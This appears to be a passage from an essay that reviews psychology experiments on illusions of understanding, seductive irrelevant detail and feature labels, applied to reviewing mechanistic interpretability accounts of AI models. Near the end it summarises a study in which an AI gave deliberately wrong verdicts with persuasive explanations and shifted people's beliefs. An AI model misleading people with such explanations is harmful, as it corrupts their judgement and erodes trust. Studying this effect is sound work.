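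Wilson mentions regression to the mean as another possible explanation. People who give an unusually high rating by mistake will tend to give a lower one next time, and those who start unusually low should move up. Regression can therefore change individual ratings, but it shouldn't lower the average of a whole group unless the researchers picked items that people had rated highly.

Meyers and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may have a separate illusion about each topic, and failing at one makes them doubt the others. Or the illusion may just be general overconfidence, which isn't specific to mechanisms. The original contrast with recipes and capitals favours the first interpretation. So does the finding by Körner and colleagues that power affects general overconfidence much more than the illusion. The question is still open, partly because Meyers and colleagues did not include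 procedures or facts among their topics.

On either interpretation, a drop in someone's rating doesn't measure how little they know about that topic. This limits what reviewers can learn by explaining an account back to themselves. If the exercise lowers a reviewer's confidence in every account equally, it can correct overconfidence but can't help the reviewer tell which accounts deserve more confidence.

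Explaining may still provide some information about the topic itself. In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works raised their rating for speedometers afterwards and lowered their ratings for everything else. The same happened with snow. Perhaps they found they could explain the topic better than they had expected, although nobody checked whether their explanations were right.

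### Feeling that one understands because others do

A reviewer's confidence could also come from knowing that other people understand the subject. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in 2016 with made-up natural phenomena, so participants could have no real knowledge of them. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the knowledge was easily accessible, as Wilson recounts.

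Sloman and Rabb's explanation is that people do not clearly separate their own knowledge from their community's. For example, almost everyone "knows" that humans need oxygen, but few can say why. Wilson also cites evidence that people think they know more about a subject when they believe they can easily look it up online.

Reviewers of mechanistic accounts could plausibly show this effect, since they often rely on a team with far more computing power and better access to the model. Knowing that thirty people spent months on a circuit may make it feel familiar. But the effect could well be smaller for reviewers than for Sloman and Rabb's participants, who had almost no other information. A reviewer has a long technical paper and may notice many things in it that they don't understand.

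*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as AI systems supply information ever more smoothly. People may assume that a system knows more than it does, or mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one. This is a reasonable worry about explanations that a language model writes, but the prediction is not evidence that reviewers are affected.

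### Specialists and working scientists

Expertise does not necessarily remove the illusion. In Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil's 2016 paper *The Curse of Expertise*, people with more education were fairly accurate about how well they could explain familiar topics, but they overestimated their ability to explain topics from the subject they had studied at university. Fisher and Keil attribute this to forgetting, since people remember that they once knew the details but don't notice how many they have lost.

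That is evidence that the illusion isn't limited to novices. It is weaker evidence that a referee who works on sparse autoencoders every day has it, because graduates who studied a subject years ago have had much more time to forget. If forgetting is the cause, the specialists most at risk may be senior people who supervise work they used to do themselves. Journals and safety teams are also likely to ask these people for a judgement.

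Ylikoski gives several reasons to think that working scientists have the illusion too. Scientists use the same cognitive mechanisms as everyone else, and their training does little to correct this problem. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which often end up vague or implicit in the discussion section. Unlike the participants in the zipper experiments, scientists have no correct expert explanation to check theirs against. They also depend on colleagues in other fields whose competence they can't judge directly and who have reasons to overstate what they understand.

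He then lists seven possible sources of the illusion in science, one of which fits interpretability particularly well. Scientists often study a phenomenon through a difficult theory or model, and after working hard to master the model, they may mistake that mastery for an understanding of the phenomenon. Researchers trace circuits in Haiku through a replacement model. Someone who has become good at reading attribution graphs understands that model, and could easily feel that they understand Haiku equally well.

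Another source of the illusion is vagueness about what the explanation is meant to explain. "How Haiku finds the capital" could mean why it answers "Austin" instead of "Sacramento", or why it names a capital instead of another Texas city. The Texas features help answer the first question, and the "say a capital" features help answer the second. Ylikoski recommends stating the contrast explicitly, which takes little effort and would make many mechanistic accounts easier to check.

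Ylikoski admits that his list is somewhat speculative and that he found little relevant empirical research. He also allows that some of these factors could make scientists underestimate their understanding. He thinks the illusion is common in science, and his argument makes that worth taking seriously, but he has no measurements of how common or how large it is. *The Flatland Fallacy* similarly argues, also without measurements, that psychology researchers are prone to mistake simple explanations for real understanding.

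There are reasons to expect scientists to do better than the participants in these experiments. Ylikoski counts the ability to control a thing as one sign of understanding it. The researchers who replaced Haiku's Texas features with California ones and got "Sacramento" showed such control, which the participants who explained zippers did not have to do. A reviewer who only reads about the Haiku experiment has not shown that control personally, but can still give the result proper weight.

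Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, considers the view that scientists' understanding may be nearly as coarse as a layperson's, and observes that science works anyway. He attributes this to scientists learning to use what other people understand. So gaps in one person's knowledge need not make the group's conclusions unreliable. For a mechanistic account, this depends on somebody having checked each part, rather than each reviewer assuming that another has.

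*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) distinguishes illusions from incomplete explanations. Scientific explanations are always incomplete, so if every incomplete explanation counted as an illusion, all scientists would have illusions all the time. Heck thinks scientists can avoid illusions by treating their explanations as provisional, and he recommends preregistration and formal models to expose mistakes. This seems right, since a researcher who says that the Texas step is only part of how Haiku gets to "Austin" has an incomplete explanation but no illusion about it.

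The best test of Ylikoski's claim would be to ask interpretability researchers how well they understand a published circuit, then have them predict the results of interventions they haven't seen. None of the experiments described so far tested scientists on their own subject in anything like this way. Until someone does, the case for the illusion among specialists rests on the well-supported but weaker claim that education doesn't fully protect against it.

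### Overrating oneself and accepting a false account

The experiments with zippers and snow measure how confident people are in their own knowledge, and do not show that people accept false accounts. Someone who lowers their rating after trying to explain a zipper hasn't rejected a wrong theory of zippers, and may never have had a theory. A reviewer could overestimate how well they understand a correct mechanistic account, or fully understand a false one.

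Research on physics videos is closer to the reviewer's problem because someone else provides the explanation. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) defines an illusion by learners' beliefs about the explanation as well as about themselves. Learners have to believe that the explanation is correct and easy to understand, that they have understood the concept, and that they need no more teaching. If the explanation is wrong, a learner who believes all this has an illusion even if they understood the video exactly.

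Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer ran two experiments on whether doing tasks after a video reduces the illusion of understanding. The first, with 244 physics students, compared just watching a video with watching it and then applying its content to a new situation. Applying the content reduced the illusion immediately afterwards by 0.69 standard deviations. The second experiment, with 175 students, compared such tasks with simpler ones that only required remembering the video. In the long term, both kinds worked about equally well.

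Judging by the reported statistics, the first result seems to come from a before-and-after comparison within one group of 89 students. If so, some of the improvement could come from answering the same questions twice, as in the control groups of Meyers and colleagues. The result still supports asking reviewers to do more than read an account, such as working out what it implies for a new prompt.

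Students with less prior knowledge were more prone to the illusion. This result is more encouraging about specialists than Fisher and Keil's, but the two are compatible. Knowing more physics may help people notice what a new explanation leaves out, even though having once studied a subject makes them overestimate how much of it they can still explain. Reviewers of a new mechanistic account are probably more often judging a new explanation than recalling something they once studied.

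*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, an experiment by Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, is the most direct test of whether people accept a false account. It compared a scientifically correct video with one that taught a common misconception. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude from it that such misconceptions can leave learners with a strong but unjustified sense of having understood. So a false explanation can be satisfying, which is a part of the reviewer's problem that the zipper experiments leave out. But misconceptions become common because they seem natural to people. Most people have no intuitions about activations in a language model, so a false account of them would lack this advantage.

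Making people aware of their ignorance may not make them better at rejecting false accounts. Ylikoski cites psychological research on an "explanation effect", in which people find a hypothesis more probable after explaining how it could be true. To explain it, they have to treat it as true for a while, and some of that belief remains. So reviewers who explain a circuit in their own words could become more sure that it is correct even as they become less sure that they understand it.

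The effects on people's opinions are also uncertain. An influential 2013 study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people's political views became more moderate after they tried to explain how policies work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio could not reproduce this in three preregistered attempts, published in 2021. People can apparently realize they don't understand a policy and still support it as strongly as before.

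When people do change their minds, they may be deferring to experts. In earlier experiments, Meyers and colleagues asked people to try to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the US economy. Participants then revised their opinions more when told of a consensus among professional economists than when told of the same consensus among members of the public. Trying to explain how a helicopter takes flight had the same effect on economic opinions. Deferring to economists about trade is often sensible, but a reviewer's job is to check the experts. A reviewer who has just failed to explain a circuit might put more trust in the team that found it, even if the team is wrong.

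## Experiments on irrelevant detail in explanations

Reviewers judge explanations written by others. Psychologists have studied such judgments by adding irrelevant science to an explanation and checking whether people rate it more highly. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues reported the best-known result, the seductive allure effect of irrelevant neuroscience, in 2008.

### The curse of knowledge and the frontal lobes

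Weisberg's team wrote explanations of 18 psychological phenomena. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when 50% do.

The team wrote four explanations of each phenomenon. Two gave a reason for it, and two were circular, which means they only restated the finding in other words. One of each kind also mentioned the brain:

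| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | People have trouble taking another point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | The same reason, plus a statement that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. |
| Circular | People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. | The same restatement, plus the same statement about the frontal lobe. |

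Mentioning the frontal lobe adds nothing to either explanation, because where something happens in the brain doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know.

Eighty-one laypeople, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations among laypeople and students but not among experts, according to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. The experts were less satisfied with good explanations when these included neuroscience.

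This result is encouraging for specialist reviewers, but it comes from only 48 experts. Each expert saw explanations either all with neuroscience or all without it, so the study compared two groups of about 24 if the experts were divided evenly. A comparison that small would miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than not. The experts probably also differed from the laypeople in other ways, such as age and experience of judging research, so something other than their knowledge of neuroscience may have protected them.

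The circular explanations were uninformative rather than false, so the experiment tested whether people notice that an explanation is missing. This is probably easier than noticing that a real explanation is wrong.

### Longer explanations and a misplaced "because"

The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) raise this objection and a subtler one about wording in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. In the original circular explanation, the curse happens "because" people make more mistakes about what others know, which is a restatement. In the version with neuroscience, the curse happens "because" of the frontal lobe, and the restatement follows in a separate sentence. Readers may have found the circularity harder to spot in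 that version, which would also explain why neuroscience helped only the circular explanations.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved the neuroscience to a separate sentence at the end of each explanation and ran four experiments with 385 college students. The neuroscience still raised ratings, for good explanations as well as circular ones. It raised them more than irrelevant social science or irrelevant material from the hard sciences did, so the added length can't fully account for the effect. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were no less affected.

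Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, dealt with length in the opposite way, by also writing short versions of the neuroscience explanations. More than 300 students and online workers rated explanations of four phenomena on the same scale from −3 to +3:

| | Average rating | Average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | With: 0.34 | Without: 0.11 | 0.23 |
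| Length | Long: 0.34 | Short: 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Quality | Good: 0.58 | Circular: −0.13 | 0.71 |

Length and neuroscience independently raised ratings. Irrelevant neuroscience raised them about a third as much as replacing a restatement with a real explanation did. The effect was clear for only two of the four phenomena, and for one of the others it was slightly reversed.

In a second study, 255 people chose between a good explanation and a circular one. They usually picked the good one, except when only the circular one mentioned neuroscience. An editor faces a similar choice when one of two submissions has more impressive-looking material. A third study, with 159 people, found that technical terms were no more persuasive than plain references to the brain, so asking authors to remove jargon may not solve the problem.

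The preference for longer explanations matters for mechanistic accounts because these are often very long, and experiments with users of AI systems have found a similar preference. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations with more causal factors. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes contains many such factors.

### Pictures of brains

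In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported a similar effect for pictures. People rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the articles included a brain scan than when they had a bar chart or no image. One invented article argued that watching television could improve maths skills because watching television and doing maths both activate the temporal lobe.

Martha Farah and Cayce Hook pointed out in 2013 that the scan contained information the bar chart lacked. The chart showed only the total activation in the temporal lobe, while the scan showed that the two activities used similar areas within it. The article's argument depended on that similarity, so readers had good reason to find the scan more persuasive.

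Other researchers also failed to replicate the effect. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Combined with the original data, these gave an average difference of 0.07 points on a 4-point scale. In three experiments with 988 people, Hook and Farah found no effect on judgements of reasoning.

Farah and Hook suggest that the claim survived partly because it seemed plausible. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* had already praised the experiment on neuroscience text but also warned of "the allure of that which confirms what we already thought we knew". People who distrust interpretability research should be equally careful about assuming that its diagrams mislead reviewers.

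The objection about information applies to those diagrams too. A reviewer who finds an explanation more convincing with an attribution graph than without one may be responding to evidence, because the graph shows which features connect to which. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to compare the graph with text that describes the same connections.

### Reduction and prestige

Length doesn't fully explain the seductive allure effect, so researchers have looked for other causes. Neuroscience may benefit from its prestige, or people may believe that the brain is the best explanation of anything mental. People may also like any reductive explanation, meaning one that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes. This last possibility would matter most for explanations of AI models, because mechanistic accounts are reductive by design. A reviewer with this preference would like an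 account because it described a model's parts, whether or not it described them correctly.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this idea in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, using 24 phenomena from six fields ranked from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry down to physics. Half of the 259 participants read explanations that included irrelevant information from the next field down. For physics, the information was about smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

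One phenomenon was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby, even if there are no females to attract. The good explanation was that males are territorial and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The bad one was that this behaviour is common in the mating season. The reductive versions added that aggressive behaviour is associated with testosterone.

Reductive explanations received an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for the others. The difference was statistically clear only for psychology and borderline for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. People rated social science explanations lower when they mentioned psychology (0.90) than when they did not (1.13), which doesn't fit a general preference for reduction.

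The lizard example also has a flaw. Aggression is the real reason for the behaviour, but the bad explanation mentions it only in the reductive version, in the sentence about testosterone. Some readers may have rated that version higher because it hinted at the right answer.

Later attempts to repeat the result failed. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials and did not find the effect. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed attempt. This one is weaker evidence because it also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect much.

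The prestige of neuroscience may still explain its appeal. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues argued against this because material from the hard sciences was less appealing than neuroscience. But participants in the experiment by Hopkins and colleagues rated neuroscience above physics, chemistry and biology on a combined measure of rigour, difficulty and prestige. If Fernandez-Duque's students held the same view, a prestige effect would also make neuroscience more appealing than the hard sciences.

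It is unclear which of these causes would carry over to AI. A general preference for reductive explanations would apply directly to mechanistic accounts, but the evidence for that preference is now weak. The appeal of neuroscience has better support, and interpretability borrows some of its terms, such as "neuron" and "circuit". These experiments did not test whether the borrowed terms have the same appeal.

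### A small average effect, mostly on satisfaction

Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin conducted a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, excluding participants with relevant expertise. Väth and colleagues cite it as confirming the effect. On average, adding neuroscience raised the outcomes by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). Assuming ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who reads an explanation with neuroscience has about a 57% chance of rating it higher than a randomly chosen person who reads it without neuroscience, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect.

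The results also varied widely, and about 87% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be from −0.22 to 0.72. Excluding eight outliers lowered the average effect to 0.20 and narrowed this range to 0.00 to 0.40. There were also signs that small studies with null results had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

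Much of the variation seemed to depend on what the experimenters asked. Bennett and McLaughlin excluded outliers and looked at experiments in which each person saw only one version. In these, adding neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and felt understanding by 0.28 standard deviations. It raised convincingness, usually measured as agreement with the main point, by only 0.09. Results from mock trials were mixed, and brain images alone usually did not change the verdict.

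In an experiment by Rebecca Rhodes and colleagues, adding neuroscience to the material raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect. But it did not make the material more convincing or change how well people spotted a flaw in the research.

If this pattern holds for mechanistic accounts, irrelevant detail will sway a reviewer's answer to "Do you feel you understand this?" more than their answer to "Is this correct?". A review form should then ask for the probability that a specific claim is true rather than a rating of how clear or insightful the account is.

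One reason for caution is that Bennett and McLaughlin noticed the contrast only after seeing the data. Another is that 11 of the 18 experiments on convincingness were McCabe and Castel's brain-image study and its ten replications, so the figure could be low because pictures have little effect rather than because people are hard to convince. However, the other seven experiments also found very small effects, between −0.08 and 0.12.

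The effect was larger, at 0.28, when the same person saw material both with and without neuroscience. In one experiment by Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation if people had already seen a version without it, but had no effect if they saw the image first. Someone who reviews one paper at a time may therefore be less affected than a committee that compares a plain account with a more elaborate one.

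### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online study whose participants had a much wider range of expertise than those in most earlier experiments. They analysed 1,624 ratings from 430 people. Some had no high school diploma, while 51 were postdocs, lecturers or professors in neuroscience and related fields, and another 33 had a PhD in those fields. Each participant could rate four of the original 18 phenomena, one in each of the four versions.

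Adding neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mainly among people with less expertise (interaction p < 0.001). The statistical model's estimates suggest that the benefit disappears somewhere between a degree in natural science and a PhD in neuroscience. The experts rated circular explanations lower when they included neuroscience. If interpretability is similar, irrelevant technical detail might still impress a regulator with a general science degree, while a specialist might rate the explanation lower because of it.

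People who resist irrelevant detail may still struggle to recognise a good explanation. The average ratings were 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for circular ones, a small gap on a scale from −3 to +3. Väth and colleagues had predicted that the gap would grow with expertise, but found no clear evidence of this. Some experts gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that only restated the finding. Ratings depended about as much on which phenomenon was being explained as on the quality of the explanation.

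Väth and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants but had usable ratings from only 430, so they could have missed a moderate benefit of expertise. An earlier experiment suggests that such a benefit exists. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. According to Väth and colleagues, these participants rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap of 2.19 points. The gap was 1.23 among the students and online workers in the study of lizards and other phenomena.

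But according to Bennett and McLaughlin's summary of the 2019 study, training in one science did not protect people from irrelevant material in another. They also conclude that introductory courses are not enough. This is a problem for mechanistic accounts because a reviewer may have to judge claims about several subjects. For example, an expert on sparse autoencoders who reviews an account of how a model reasons about chemistry may have no training in chemistry.

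### Whether irrelevant detail hides bad explanations

As with fluency, irrelevant detail makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones only if it raises ratings of the bad ones more. The original experiment found this larger increase for bad explanations among laypeople and students. Hopkins and colleagues found it among online workers but not clearly among undergraduates. Neither Fernandez-Duque and colleagues nor the online study by Väth and colleagues found that the benefit was limited to circular explanations.

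The most surprising result comes from a classroom demonstration that Väth and colleagues ran at the University of Göttingen between 2008 and 2022. In it, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to +2. The students liked the good explanation much less when it included neuroscience:

| | Good, plain | Good, with irrelevant detail | Bad, plain | Bad, with irrelevant detail |
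|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers (Hopkins and colleagues) | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Göttingen students (Väth and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Among the online workers, irrelevant detail reduced the gap in ratings between good and bad explanations from 1.19 points to 0.81, because it raised the ratings of the bad ones. Among the Göttingen students, the gap fell from 0.87 to 0.21, mostly because the detail lowered the rating of the good one. So irrelevant detail can make readers worse at telling good explanations from bad ones even when they dislike it, perhaps because the real reason is harder to find.

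The classroom data cover only one phenomenon, and Väth and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance. Results also differed between years, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students. The original experiment had 81 laypeople, although each rated many explanations.

Even if irrelevant detail boosts good and bad explanations equally, it can cause mistakes when only some of them include it. An online worker who compared a plain good explanation with an embellished bad one would, on average, rate the good one 0.72 points higher instead of 1.19. Reviewers of mechanistic accounts face the same problem, because some teams can produce far more analysis and better diagrams than others.

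### A meaningless equation in an abstract

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports the experiment closest to peer review. Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science, suspected that people in his new field were too impressed by equations. He recruited 200 people online with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of the research in two real abstracts from 0 to 100, after reading that conference organisers often select research this way.

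One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson randomly chose one of them and added a sentence saying that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects", along with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

| Field of degree | People | Extra points for the abstract with the equation |
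|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation clearly raised ratings in the last two groups. Experience of reading research didn't seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as strong in people who had read over 100 reports as in people who had read 10 to 100.

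Most referees of interpretability papers have technical degrees, so an irrelevant equation alone probably wouldn't impress them much. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the first group runs from about −6 to 3 points, so a small benefit is possible. These readers also had a fairly easy task, since anyone comfortable with equations could see that the symbols had nothing to do with foraging. The 30 million features in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku are a harder case, because the number is accurate and relevant but doesn't show that any particular feature is labeled correctly.

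Policymakers may be more like Eriksson's other participants, since many have degrees in law, economics or the humanities. They may have to decide whether a developer's account of its model is good enough. Only 12% of Eriksson's participants had a PhD, and the task paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so officials who spend weeks on a decision might do better.

### When a name passes for an explanation

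In a play by Molière, examiners applaud a medical student for explaining that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether people are satisfied with a name as an explanation.

In Giffin and colleagues' first experiment, 160 adults each read about someone who behaved strangely. One story was about Randy, who took an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokingly told him to. Some participants read that Randy did this because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The rest read the same explanation, except that it called the tendency "Depathapy". The researchers had invented the word, and it added no other information about Randy, but participants who read it found the explanation more satisfying.

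A further experiment supported the idea that this happens partly because people take a name as a sign that the behaviour has an underlying cause, even if nobody says what the cause is. Giffin and colleagues note that this inference can be reasonable. People often name a condition because they have found something that produces it, and medieval scholars believed that a "virtue" was a real power inside the opium.

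People seem to prefer explanations that use familiar labels. In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman compared labels that a community commonly uses with labels that it doesn't. People rated explanations with uncommon labels as less comprehensive and less natural, whether or not the labels provided any information, and even when groups of experts had coined them.

Interpretability researchers often name features, as in the claim that Haiku names a capital because its "say a capital" features are active. If researchers chose that name because the features are active when the model is about to name a capital, the claim is nearly circular, like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. A reader could be satisfied with it and still not know what activates the features or how they affect the output.

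In this case, the name is more than a dormitive virtue, because the researchers also suppressed the features and Haiku then produced words that were not capitals. People who infer a cause from the name happen to be right, but they would probably make the same inference about an untested feature, since its name would look the same.

A familiar label such as "Texas" may also lead readers to assume that a feature represents everything they associate with the state, when researchers have found only that it is active on certain texts and has certain effects. Hemmatian and Sloman's results suggest that "Texas" would make an explanation seem better than an unfamiliar technical term for the same feature would. As the field's technical terms become common, explanations that use them may also start to seem better without any new evidence. These last two points are extrapolations, because the experiments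 tested everyday categories, not features.

Reviewers can check how much a feature's name makes an explanation convincing by replacing the name with an arbitrary number. The claim "Suppressing feature group 12 stops Haiku from naming capitals" is still informative and testable. But someone who reads "Haiku names capitals because feature group 12 is active" will now ask how anyone knows that. If an explanation is no longer convincing after the replacement, the reviewer should ask for the evidence behind each name.

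## Experiments on people reading explanations of AI systems

It is usually hard to test whether readers can tell that an explanation of an AI system is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the system works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing the system. They showed 200 people a series of irregular curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The researchers had built the curves themselves, adding a peak to each class A curve and a valley to each class B curve, at a random position among other ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap over each curve highlighted the part the AI had supposedly used.

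For one group, the highlighted region matched the added peak or valley completely. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the region sideways so that the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

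| Correctness of heatmap | People | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness. That 37% is about 18 people, but only two people in the 55% group could describe the rule, and nobody in it predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly. The group had also just received feedback on 20 practice guesses, on which it did no better than chance.

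So the ratings followed correctness, but only weakly. If a reader is equally likely to have a 100% correct heatmap or a 55% correct one, their saying "I understand" raises the probability that it is the fully correct one from 50% to 61% (a likelihood ratio of 59/37, or about 1.6). Accurate prediction is much better evidence. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, which nobody did at 70% or 55%. Failing to predict is weaker evidence against an explanation, since the other 28 people predicted fewer than 16 answers even with a fully correct heatmap.

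Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. When the heatmaps were less correct, this correlation mostly disappeared. The analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds, reviewers would need to know that an explanation is correct before they could trust their feeling of having understood it.

The experiment differs from a review. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality, and someone who saw good and bad ones side by side might notice the difference. Only about a third had a technical background. Heatmaps also mark part of the input, while mechanistic explanations describe parts inside the model.

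### Longer explanations and more confident readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each was right. When the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' internal states therefore contained information about which answers were reliable, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

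In one experiment, 179 people saw some answers with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with none. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Both figures are probably low because the researchers also instructed the models to express certainty or uncertainty regardless of whether the answer was right.

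Length therefore had the same effect on participants as good writing had on the hypothetical Reviewer C, who raised every rating by the same amount. But Reviewer C could already tell correct accounts from incorrect ones fairly well, whereas these participants hardly could. They mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and on the multiple-choice questions they did no better with a model's help than the model did alone. A specialist might use the extra text to find mistakes, so longer explanations could help specialists tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

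Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy in the same study when they reanalyzed the ratings, keeping only cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, for example "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People who write mechanistic explanations could similarly state how sure they are of each step, though this helps only if they have a good idea of where they are likely to be wrong.

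Explanations can also raise people's confidence without much improving their ability to predict a model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related ones. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanations of its answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each accuracy figure comes from about 700 predictions, so the two-point gain could easily be chance. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from the order of the experiment, since the explanations appeared only in the second phase.

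The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. One concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger because an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth give this comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer. Some people who relied on such details changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

### A system that could not see colour

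*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a specific defect. The systems tested answered questions about pictures and explained their answers, but were given some of the pictures in greyscale. Participants saw every picture in colour and did not know about the change. When asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "summer" for the colour version because the grass was green. For the greyscale version, it answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry", although that picture contained no green.

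Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. They rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. For the greyscale pictures, averaging over the different systems and question sets gives these ratings:

| Ability | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognising materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
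| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations led participants to rate the systems' colour recognition more highly when the systems had been given greyscale pictures. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence. This seems right for colour, but the illusion was modest. The researchers had chosen greyscale pictures that the systems got wrong, and the ratings stayed low because participants could see the mistakes.

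The higher ratings for shapes may have been correct, since a system can see shapes in greyscale. Explanations led people to overrate the system's ability to see colour, but they raised the ratings for shapes and materials by more, so colour stood out slightly more as the weakest ability.

In some of the studies that Baer and colleagues review, explanations increased trust even when they were incorrect, while in others, nonsensical or mostly incorrect explanations reduced it. Readers apparently notice some bad explanations, perhaps mainly the obviously bad ones.

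### Reasons for believing a false headline

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that were false but hard to dismiss. The 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only verdicts, and others also saw explanations that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected for quality.

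For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation clearly made both errors worse, by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total shift. A reviewer who reads the claim "Haiku gets to Austin through Texas" from a respected laboratory may likewise be partly persuaded before looking at any diagram.

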